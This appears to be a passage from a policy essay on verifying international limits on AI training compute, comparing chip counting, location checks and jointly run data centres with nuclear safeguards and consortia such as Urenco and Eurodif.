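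Nuclear power has low distinguishability, as the planners of 1946 found, but also low integration. An inspector who tours an enrichment plant learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets. The officials didn't mention any risk to the country's defences, and West Germany eventually accepted inspection.

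The main AI facilities compare as follows.

| Facility | Can an inspector tell permitted from forbidden? | What else would the inspector see? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fab | Not from outside. Inside, the masks that carry each chip's pattern reveal what the fab is making | Other customers' designs for phones, cars and weapons, and the fab's own methods |
| Finished AI chip | Yes, if the rule limits how many chips a state has. No, if it limits what they do | Little beyond who owns how many |
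| Data centre | The building and its power supply are easy to see, but many jobs look alike from outside | Models, customers' data and perhaps intelligence work |

Whether inspection is enough for chips depends on what the rule limits. A limit on the number of chips is fairly similar to a limit on missiles in silos, because an inspector can count them without knowing what they are for. A limit on training is much closer to a limit on spacecraft that can repair or wreck a satellite, because the inspector has to know how the chips are used. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) objects that governments designed count-and-cap verification for weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. This is a good objection to counting chips to verify their use, but a weak one to counting them to limit how much a state can compute.

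### The price in secrets

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to agree on limits that leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. A state can ease fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war. A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating without making the inspected state less secure, and sometimes no level of access achieves both.

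Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons programme to protect, but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were never convinced that Iraq had given up its weapons for good, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't agree to general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could reliably track.

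Coe and Vaynman's model begins with a state deciding whether to cheat on a deal that has no inspectors. Ignoring the discount on future benefits, the deal can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total value of keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

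Suppose cheating costs 2, has a 10% chance of success and would gain the cheater 100 if it succeeded, and the deal is worth 20. The expected profit from cheating is 8, so the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt. If spies and satellites provide only a 20% chance, the deal needs inspectors. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they also give the inspecting side information that would help it in a conflict, which may tempt that side to break the deal.

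If the cheater would gain 300 instead of 100, its expected profit rises to 28. Even if detection were certain, the cheater would lose at most 20, which is less than its 10% chance of succeeding before anyone notices is worth. No inspection system could therefore remove the incentive to cheat. Daley similarly argues, without the mathematics, that a leading state that expects its advantage in AI to become permanent has little reason to join a monitoring agreement. Governments therefore need to decide how much they think the forbidden model is worth before they debate inspection measures such as cameras.

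Inspecting an AI data centre could also expose an unusual number of secrets. Daley points out that a monitor checking the size of a training run might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. The monitor could also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training, which is probably the company's most valuable secret.

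### Counting plutonium and counting chips

The extraction plants that worried the UN Commission in 1946 have large successors, now called reprocessing plants. The Japanese plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected uncertainty of about 1% for the plutonium balance at such plants. For Rokkasho at full capacity, that is about 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

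The real position is worse, because the 1% is a standard deviation, roughly a typical error. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a loss, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation, or 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. Closing the accounts every month would help against a sudden theft, since the typical error on a month's plutonium is only about 7 kilograms, but a thief could still take a little each month.

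*Control of Proliferation*, a chapter of a 1977 study for the US Congress, concluded that accounting in a large plant could not reveal the removal of 10 kilograms of plutonium in time. In one design for a fuel factory with a throughput of 8 tonnes a year, a thief would have had an even chance of taking 7 kilograms in two months without the accounts revealing it, under the American rules at the time. Near-continuous measurement was expected to catch a single theft of 0.1 to 0.2 kilograms about half the time. The expected improvement was smaller at reprocessing plants because they run continuously, while a fuel factory works in batches that staff can measure separately.

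An error of 1% would be unacceptable for AI chips too. If factories made 10 million H100-equivalents a year, a bit over half the rate at which companies were shipping them at the end of 2025, a 1% error would be 100,000 chips. That is enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

Inspectors can count finished chips much more accurately than they can measure plutonium. Plutonium in a pipe is bulk material, so inspectors have to estimate how much is there. Each accelerator is a separate object with its own serial number. If the owner's list has 100,000 serial numbers and inspectors find 99,990 chips, ten are missing.

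Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If m chips are missing from a list of N and an inspector checks n of the listed chips at random, the chance of missing the loss is about (1 − n/N)^m. The table shows how many chips the inspector has to check at a site with 100,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Time at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
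| 1,000 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 100 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 16 | 17,000 | 2,800 hours |

Visiting 500 such sites every month and checking 300 chips each time would take 300,000 hours a year, the work of about 170 full-time inspectors, not counting travel and paperwork. This seems affordable, since the IAEA already employs a few hundred inspectors. The same samples would also help detect small thefts spread across many sites. If someone took 100 chips from each of 300 sites, inspectors would have only about a 26% chance of detecting the theft at any given site, but they would almost certainly detect thefts at dozens.

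Sampling works only if inspectors check that each sampled object is a working chip of the right type, not just a case with the right number on it. Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If owners write off 5% of 60 million H100-equivalents in a year, and inspectors wrongly accept 1% of those 3 million write-offs, the 30,000 hidden chips could finish a 10^26 run in a little over three months. Owners should therefore have to destroy dead chips in front of witnesses or hand them over.

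### Before a chip has a serial number

Counting is harder inside the fab because some processors on every wafer are faulty. Suppose a wafer holds 60 processors the size of an H100's and 50 of them work. To make 10 million good processors, the fab has to print 12 million. If someone falsely labels one good processor in a hundred as faulty, 100,000 go missing and the apparent yield falls from 83.3% to 82.5%. Yields probably vary more than that from batch to batch, so the accounts would look normal. Losses at the extraction plants of 1946 could have been hidden in the same way.

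Inspectors also run into trade secrets here, because the figure they need most is a fab's yield. Companies such as TSMC guard their yields closely from competitors such as Samsung, because yield reveals a fab's costs and how well it has mastered a process.

Inspectors can narrow the gap by counting wafers, which fabs identify and track individually through production, and by watching staff destroy rejected processors. They can also compare their counts with the memory makers' accounts. Each H100 uses five HBM stacks, so anyone who diverted 100,000 of the processors would also need 500,000 stacks from another company and a packaging line to join them. The processors are useless until they are joined to the memory, which gives inspectors some time to find them.

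MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of AI chips from fabrication through sale, transfer and installation. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The coalition could also cap total annual chip output, so that no country had enough spare production to break out of the agreement quickly.

Monitoring a chip plant would take more than occasional visits. In a 2024 report for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart surveyed possible methods. The 2025 edition describes continuous monitoring with permanent cameras, human inspectors, employee interviews and stock audits. It also suggests a chain of custody, in which each company documents how it stores and transfers components.

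Inspectors could spend most of their time at packaging plants, where chips can first be counted, as long as they had the right to enter any fab. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* applied similar reasoning to weapons in 1962. It recommended looking for "critical components", meaning items, stages or people without which nobody could make or distribute a weapon. But it warned that this was only a form of sampling, and that no agreement should confine inspectors to those points, because a violator could always find a way around them.

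The group also complained that the Soviet Union had evaded the purpose of earlier declarations by giving equipment its own designations. Chip makers can legally do something similar. After the United States restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections between chips, which kept them within the limits. Drafters should define a covered chip by what it can do and update the definition often.

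### Chips that leave the books

Evasion of American export controls gives some idea of how chips escape. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. It mapped routes through universities and through traders in Southeast Asia, and traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny.

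Nobody knows how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the number was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one cluster could finish a 10^26 run in three weeks. The real danger was lower because the smuggled chips were almost certainly of different types and scattered among many buyers.

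The largest known case may have begun at a fab. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If each had a third of an H100's speed, they would equal about 670,000 H100s, enough for 23 clusters of 29,000. To prevent this, TSMC needed to know who the customer really was. Even perfect counting at the fab wouldn't have stopped it, since TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had shipped.

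These figures are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. Export enforcers work without the help of the country that receives the chips, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources. Treaty inspectors would have legal access inside China and the United States. But a government that broke a treaty could give its own smugglers false papers, guarded buildings and a power supply.

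Nuclear inspectors have faced governments like that. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how non-proliferation treaties, Soviet-American arms limits and nuclear test bans were verified. The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems missed secret plants, as in Iraq. In those cases, other countries discovered the weapons programme, or the government gave it up, before it produced a bomb.

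This record is encouraging, but the strongest systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system with a 50% chance of catching each of three violations would catch all three one time in eight. Baker's more useful finding is that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that has the legal authority to expand quickly. He also roughly estimated that direct inspection costs for large-scale AI development would be lower than, or similar to, those for nuclear non-proliferation. He made this estimate in 2023, when there were far fewer AI chips to inspect, and assumed engineers would first develop secure and affordable ways to check them.

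### Finding out where a chip is

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates the questions of where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are doing with it. Location is the easiest to check. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection could begin immediately if states granted access.

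The remote alternative is to time a chip's reply to a message, since no signal can travel faster than light. A server with a known position sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can't be more than about 400 kilometres away along the cable. Beijing is nearly 4,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A chip can appear farther away than it is by answering late, but it can't appear closer.

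Engineers have demonstrated this method on H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms, which could include regular location checks. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

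*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed recent assessment of methods for locating chips. It compared them by whether others can verify the result, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily regulators can repeat them. Sending messages to the chip did better than video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail in their chips. CSET recommends a central system for sending these messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". In a separate cost-benefit comparison, CSET found the messages more cost-effective than physical inspection and concluded that the best system would need only a small number of visits.

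CSET also thinks supporters have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. It would give inspectors leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it wouldn't reliably find every missing chip. If an agreement covered 20 million chips and 1% failed to respond in a month, inspectors would have 200,000 to look for, most of them probably broken or switched off. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness. If someone extracts it, another machine can respond in the chip's place, and inspectors wouldn't know where the real chip is.

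CSET wants one organisation to keep track of where every chip belongs, even after several sales, and a certified third party to run the servers. These are sensible rules for American exports. In an agreement between rivals, neither country would trust servers that the other controlled, so the two would have to run the servers jointly or each keep an independent set.

### Finding out what a chip did

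A chip can stay in its declared rack all year and still help train a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues think spies and satellites have limited use here because they can't reliably reveal what another state is computing. The operator has to cooperate, and the inspectors need a way to check its claims without copying its secrets.

One approach is to account for chip time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million of them, or 8%. An operator who can prove what the chips were doing for 95% of the year has shown that too little chip time was left for such a run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes less than 0.1%, so an operator under MIRI's limit would have to account for more than 99.9% of the time. Chips at a large site probably spend more than 0.1% of their time restarting after faults.

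The accounts also have to be true. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could re-run parts of the declared work and compare the results. If 5% of the logged work were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding some of it. If only 0.1% were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Re-running the work requires its code and data, so it would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust.

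Inspectors could try to recognise training from outside, for instance by measuring the chips' power draw. This would reveal less about the work, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult when a government is trying to disguise the job. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could record what honest jobs look like.

They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links internally but a very slow one to the outside. Answers to users' questions are short texts that fit through easily, but in ordinary training the groups have to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full update is about 140 gigabytes, which would take 39 hours to send at one megabyte a second. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, 128 H100s could still reach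 10^24 FLOP on their own in under eight months, and developers are learning to exchange smaller updates less often, so the restriction needs testing as much as denatured fuel did.

A more ambitious idea is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor beside each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip can communicate with, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, and that owners could then add it to existing chips.

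The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Readiness | What the host gives up | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical counts and cameras | Possible now | Access to the halls | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Location messages | Demonstrated on H100s | The chip's rough location | Extracted keys and chips that don't answer |
| Re-running declared work | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Job records, plus code for the checks | Work missing from the records |
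| Restricted connections | Small changes to existing technology | Physical access, some flexibility | Training within one group of chips |
| FlexHEG | Under two years of development, by a 2024 estimate | Checks on the chip's activity | Tampering by a well-funded state |

Harack and colleagues estimate that data-centre rules could be made verifiable within five years by installing special verification hardware and processing its results at a jointly trusted site. They designed the scheme to work even where militaries use the same computers for secret work. But they expect drones and other mobile weapons to remain hard to verify in detail even after five years.

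Scher and Thiergart likewise found that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research, but they add that states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Twenty resident inspectors who can read the code can work out what it does without a special processor. If a government rejects those inspectors, verification has to wait until the processor is ready, and the agreement has to survive until then.

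### Whether better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. He imagines the United States and China declaring large training runs to each other. Each side worries about what the other could infer from its data, so it hands over less. The other side becomes less sure of the first side's compliance and uses better AI tools to analyse the data it has. The first side then expects those tools to uncover more of its secrets, perhaps even from data handed over years earlier, and restricts access again. Meanwhile, domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubts to demand stricter inspection.

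The test-ban talks of 1963 show how much politics affects judgments about whether inspection is enough. Inspectors were supposed to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismological calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

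Whether Daley is right depends a great deal on which data the inspectors collect. A list of serial numbers shows how much computing power a country has and roughly where it is, and better software won't extract much more from it. But with detailed power readings, an analyst with better tools might work out when a laboratory starts a new model, how often its runs fail and when it is about to release something. His argument is therefore strong for inspections that monitor how chips are used, and fairly weak for those that only count them.

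Better analysis could also let inspectors ask for less. Suppose they currently need a power reading every minute to detect a hidden run, and new software can do it with one total a day. The operator could then hand over one number a day instead of 1,440, and would be less exposed. Daley's spiral starts if inspectors still insist on minute-by-minute readings just in case. Negotiators could prevent some of this by specifying in the agreement which data inspectors get, how long they may keep them, and who must approve any increase.

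Daley's worry that better instruments could prevent an agreement by revealing too much is more serious for AI than it was for missiles. Better satellite photographs made the missile agreements of the 1970s easier to reach, although they revealed much more than missile silos. Each superpower was going to photograph the other anyway, so the agreements exposed little that was new. A data centre's logs, however, would reach a rival only because of the agreement. Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s also fits Daley's worry, but he doesn't give an example of better instruments preventing an agreement that was otherwise within reach.

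Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six verification tasks, but these were much narrower than monitoring a national network of data centres. Daley also wants rivals to test monitoring systems together before they take fixed negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

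### When inspection falls short

Inspection is unlikely to be enough when a facility can switch to forbidden work faster than other states can respond. An operator can load a different job onto a cluster in minutes, without building or moving anything. Better sensors are of limited help because they don't speed up the response. In the earlier example, monthly visits and a 60-day response allowed unsupervised clusters of up to 32,500 H100s under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors detected a violation within a day but governments still took 60 days to act, that number would rise only to about 48,000. An operator with 100,000 H100s would finish the run before governments acted. To prevent this, somebody at the site would need the power to refuse or stop the job.

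More visits also won't help if the inspectors can't recognise a violation. States can test this before they sign by having one team hide a forbidden job among ordinary ones at a trial data centre while another looks for it, using only the access and data that the agreement would allow. If the second team does little better than guessing, the agreement needs more access or a different kind of control. The American study group of 1962 urged field trials because it didn't think anyone could set the minimum level of inspection from equipment specifications alone.

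At some sites, the host also can't let inspectors see enough, however much it wants an agreement. No American president is likely to let Chinese inspectors examine the National Security Agency's computers, and China would be just as protective of its own. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make such cases less common. International management wouldn't solve the problem at the remaining sites, because a government that refuses foreign inspectors is very unlikely to accept foreign management.

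The remaining option is to limit how many chips go into an exempt site and assume the worst about how its owner uses them. A secret military centre with 5,000 H100s would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP, so an agreement that set its compute limit there could probably tolerate a few such centres. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same centre could reach it in six days.

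## Choosing a form of international operation

If inspectors can't catch misuse of a facility in time, a government has to ask who else could run it. The options include a world authority with its own staff, a company that several countries own together, and a pair of rivals who each hold a key to the same machine. Governments have built or designed all of these arrangements for nuclear technology.

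| Form | Owner | Manager | Who has the know-how | Who can stop output | Inspection still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World authority: the Atomic Development Authority (1946 plan) | The authority | The authority | Its own scientists and engineers | The authority | Searches for secret mines, visits to licensed reactors |
| Treaty company: Urenco | The British and Dutch governments and two German power companies | One company, under a committee of three governments | The three founding countries | The company; each government can also block foreign sales | International checks at the plants |
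| Shareholding: Eurodif | Shareholders from five countries | France | France | France | Checks on where the fuel goes |
| Reserve: the fuel bank in Kazakhstan | The IAEA | A Kazakh company | Nobody gains any | The IAEA | Checks on the store and on any country that draws from it |
| Joint approval: Thor missiles in Britain | Britain (missiles), United States (warheads) | British crews and American officers | Mostly the United States | Either country | Little, since both have people on site |

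### A world authority

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an operator called the Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, mined and refined the ore, and run the enrichment plants and the large reactors. It would also have kept ownership of the material it produced. A country that wanted a small research reactor would have submitted the design, obtained a licence and leased the fuel. The lease would have given the authority's staff a reason to visit, both as engineering advisers and as inspectors.

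An authority that runs its own plants can choose ones that are easy to check. The consultants thought it might leave a uranium deposit unmined because the output would be hard to audit, or choose an enrichment method because it was easier to control, whereas a company would normally choose the cheapest option. An AI authority could similarly buy only chips with built-in monitoring and lease them to customers, who would have to return them if they broke the terms.

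The authority would also have taken on much work that had little to do with preventing bombs. Its reactors would have produced large amounts of electricity, which it would have had to sell inside national economies. It would have had to compensate mine owners, decide which mines to work when the world didn't need them all, and spread its plants so that no country felt threatened by plants in neighboring countries. It would also have done research on atomic explosives, to be the first to know of new dangers. An authority that ran the leading fabs would face similar decisions, such as which phone makers get processors.

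### Urenco and Eurodif

Urenco uses centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up around 1970, mainly because none of them expected to be able to enrich uranium on its own at a competitive price. A committee of the three governments decides political questions, such as who may buy from Urenco, who may see its technology and where it may build large plants. The company handles the business. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), by an international group of experts, praises this separation and says it never disrupted the plants' operation.

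The partners had more trouble over money and technology. They had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already spent so much on its own design that in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They also invested equally in every plant at first, then raised the host country's share to two thirds and later to 90%. They brought the plants back under a single owner only after that.

Since a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco has designed plants in Britain, made centrifuges in the Netherlands and done its research in Germany. Any of the three countries may leave with a year's notice and could probably keep its existing plant running, but it would struggle to build new centrifuges. This division of work came long after centrifuge designs were stolen in the 1970s. Urenco's later agreements for plants in the United States and France are stricter, because the host country receives centrifuges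 but not the secrets of how to make them. A multinational chip company could similarly let foreign partners own shares and appoint directors while its engineers kept the production recipes secret from them.

Eurodif restricted know-how more tightly. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for one enrichment plant in France, and each was entitled to output in proportion to its investment. Only France ran the plant or had access to its technology. The IAEA group considered this a better model than Urenco for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought it would appeal only to countries that wanted fuel and had little interest in learning to make it.

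Eurodif's shareholders took on risks they couldn't judge. Italy had agreed to buy 23% of the output and had to pay for it even after its nuclear programme shrank. Iran had a similar problem, and a long dispute with France followed. When the plant later needed to switch to centrifuges, the foreign shareholders had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the new technology.

An AI facility modelled on the uranium enrichment consortium Eurodif would sell its members shares of a data centre's computing time. But customers can't learn how to enrich uranium from the enriched uranium they buy, whereas a trained model is both the product and most of the know-how. To protect that know-how, the operator would have to keep the weights and only let members send questions to the model.

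### A reserve

A reserve gives countries less reason to build their own plants by promising them a supply if their usual supplier cuts them off. The IAEA's fuel bank at Ust-Kamenogorsk in Kazakhstan received its first uranium in 2019 and holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough for one large reactor. Donors pledged about $150 million for it, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett through an American non-profit. The IAEA owns the uranium and a Kazakh company stores it.

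The 2005 group had considered such a bank and worried that a country in need would have to win over the 35 governments on the IAEA's board. The board dealt with this by agreeing the conditions in advance and leaving each request to the agency's director general. The group had also expected recipients to give up enrichment, but the bank doesn't require this, probably because many developing countries wouldn't have accepted it. No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank yet.

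A stock of AI chips would be a poor reserve because it would soon be out of date. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a stock that equals 1% of it today will equal 0.3% in a year and less than 0.03% in three. Governments could instead sign contracts that entitle a country to computing time on whatever chips are current when it needs them. The IAEA group called the nuclear equivalent a "virtual" fuel bank. Either kind of reserve might persuade a country to accept limits on its own data centres, but neither would stop anyone from training a forbidden model.

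### Joint approval

Some facilities run only if several parties consent. From 1959 to 1963, British crews operated 60 American-made Thor nuclear missiles at bases in England. A British officer held the launch key and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither country could use a missile alone.

Digital keys could do the same for computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a small extra processor on each AI chip that needs a signed certificate from an outside party. If the party stops renewing the certificate, the chip slows down or stops.

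Harack and colleagues point out that a government holding the keys to its own chips can leave an agreement with all the chips still working. If a rival holds the keys, leaving may make the chips useless, but until then the government needs the rival's permission to use its own hardware. The parties can also divide the keys among several countries, but if every country has to sign, losing a single key blocks all new licences.

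Requiring fewer signatures makes the system more reliable but easier to corrupt. Suppose five parties vote on jobs, and each has an independent 10% chance of blocking a harmless one. If all five have to agree, 59% of harmless jobs go ahead. If four are enough, 92% do, and if three are enough, 99% do. Now suppose each party also has an independent 10% chance of approving a forbidden job, through bribery or carelessness. The chance that such a job gets through is 1 in 100,000 with five signatures, about 1 in 2,200 with four and about 1 in 120 with three. On these figures, four out of five looks like a good compromise. But real votes aren't independent, and if two of the five are close allies who always vote together, requiring four signatures gives much less protection.

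### How the 2005 group compared its options

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, appointed the expert group in 2004. The group compared each arrangement with a national plant under existing inspection. Its two main criteria were whether an arrangement would prevent the spread of weapons and whether it would give countries a reliable supply. The other five criteria mattered mostly for their effect on those two. The table's last column gives a rough equivalent for AI.

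| Criterion | What the group considered | Equivalent for a data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing proliferation | Diversion, theft, leaks of technology, secret parallel plants, and seizure by the host | Forbidden jobs, stolen weights, secret clusters, and seizure by the host |
| Assured supply | Credible guarantees, price, public acceptance, safety | Whether users get the computing time they paid for |
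| Location | Special legal territory, a country that already has the technology, or one that doesn't | A neutral country, or one with leading AI companies |
| Access to technology | Full, assembly and maintenance, operation only, or none | Access to weights and training code |
| Partners' involvement | From buying the product up to joint research, design and construction | From buying computing time up to designing models together |
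| Special safeguards | Checks on key equipment, and checks that continue if the arrangement ends | Monitoring that continues after a country withdraws |
| Other inducements | Trade benefits, security guarantees, help with other energy sources | Trade benefits, security guarantees, access to chips and models |

The mildest options would have left plants with their owners and only added a guarantee of supply, from the suppliers themselves, a group of governments or the IAEA. The stronger options were to convert a national plant into a multinational one or to build a new joint plant. Conversion needs no construction and can bring an uninspected plant under inspection, but buyers might need several such plants, in countries with different politics, before they felt their supply was secure. New joint plants would let partners watch one another and share costs, but more people might learn how to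 enrich uranium.

The IAEA group didn't rank its options, partly because a feature that helped with one criterion could hurt another. For example, bringing in engineers from five countries improves supply if they are good, and makes secret diversion harder unless they all collude, but each of them can take the knowledge home. The group thought inspectors might be able to do less at plants with mixed staff. That seems reasonable for theft by insiders, but mixed staffing doesn't help if the host government expels the foreigners and keeps the plant, a risk the group called "breakout".

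The group wanted countries to join voluntarily, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a binding rule would have changed that bargain. It suggested starting with better supply contracts and guarantees, then converting existing plants and building joint ones. Governments have mostly not gone beyond contracts and guarantees. The main exception is a centre at Angarsk in Siberia, where Russia sold small shares to Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine on terms much like Eurodif's. A binding rule might be legally simpler for AI, because no treaty gives countries a comparable right to train advanced models. It would probably be harder politically, since American and Chinese companies already own the facilities.

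### What the AI proposals would run

The names of proposed AI bodies can be misleading, because an "agency" or a "consortium" may run a laboratory or merely write standards.

| Proposal | What it would operate | What it would inspect or license | Who could stop a training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutually verified data centre | A site for confidential checks, and possibly a large shared cluster | Other data centres, by checking their records at the site | Either side, for runs at the site |
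| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | The only laboratory allowed to build the most advanced AI | Everyone else's computing, to enforce the ban | The consortium |
| CERN-style laboratory | A shared laboratory | Nothing | Its management, for its own runs |
| Pooled compute | Shared computers | Nothing | The manager, for jobs on those computers |
| International AI Agency | Nothing | Developers and data centres | National regulators |
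| Secure Chips Agreement | Nothing | Chip exports | Nobody directly; exporters can withhold new chips |
| US-led allied partnership | A joint project for frontier training | Nothing by itself | Its members, for the project's runs |

Harack and colleagues designed their data centre mainly to check other sites, but also discuss using it for training. A neutral country or an international institution would control it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. A shared cluster would have some advantages over national ones. Inspectors could check a model in the building where it was trained, and a country that quit the agreement would lose the chips it had placed there. Rivals could increase their stakes gradually and at the same pace. Construction could start now, but nobody has publicly shown how to protect such a site against the best state hackers.

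MAGIC is the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its own laboratory would need no foreign inspectors if the staff came from many member states, so most inspection would take place elsewhere, to make sure that nobody else was doing the same work.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has a much narrower role. Its members pay for the particle accelerators, each has one vote on its council, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AI laboratory on this model could give smaller countries access to research they couldn't afford alone. But it wouldn't prevent a company from training a larger model elsewhere, and CERN's practice of publishing results would be disastrous if applied to the weights of a dangerous model.

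Pooled compute has the same limitation. Half the time on the LUMI supercomputer belongs to its European Union owner, and the countries that helped pay for it share the other half in proportion to their contributions. LUMI's managers can turn down a user, but that user can still rent chips elsewhere.

Belfield's International AI Agency would resemble the IAEA in name and purpose, but it would not operate any facilities. It would help national regulators agree on standards. It would also monitor compliance, promote access to AI, and eventually send auditors into data centres. His Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by stopping exports of the best chips to countries that didn't comply. Belfield expects this threat to work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. That is true for a country trying to lead the field, but such a country could still use the chips it already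 owns.

The agency could also be slow to gain access. Belfield notes that the IAEA took 13 years to settle its model inspection agreement. He thinks the AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Only the fourth institution he proposes, a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, would run frontier training. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the partnership's last phase, so for years the partnership would do little to reassure China.

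Some recent proposals rely on outside checks too. MIRI's draft would monitor data centres but leave them with their owners. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Neither approach needs an international manager unless inspectors turn out to be too slow.

### A job at a jointly managed data centre

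Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP and allow those between 10^24 and 10^26 only at joint sites. One site, in a neutral country, has 100,000 H100s. An international body owns it and appoints the manager. The United States, China and the manager each hold a key, and every large job needs all three.

An American drug company wants 10,000 of the chips for 15 days to train a model of protein structures. At 40% utilisation, the training run would use 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The times in the table, other than the 15 days of training, are guesses.

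| Stage | Days | Who can refuse | Result of a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | 2 | The American government, as sponsor, and the manager | The job doesn't enter the queue |
| Review and approval | 10 | The United States, China and the manager; the company can also withdraw | The job doesn't start |
| Loading | 1 | The manager, if the files have changed | The files go back for review |
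| Training | 15 | Any key holder, every day | The job pauses |
| Release | 5 | Any key holder | The model stays on site or the manager deletes it |

The company applies through its government because the agreement is between states. The Atomic Development Authority would have dealt with countries for the same reason. The application gives the job's purpose, the number of chips and the number of days. It also includes a cryptographic commitment to the code and data, a short string computed from the files. The string doesn't reveal the files' contents, but anyone who later sees the files can use it to check that they haven't changed.

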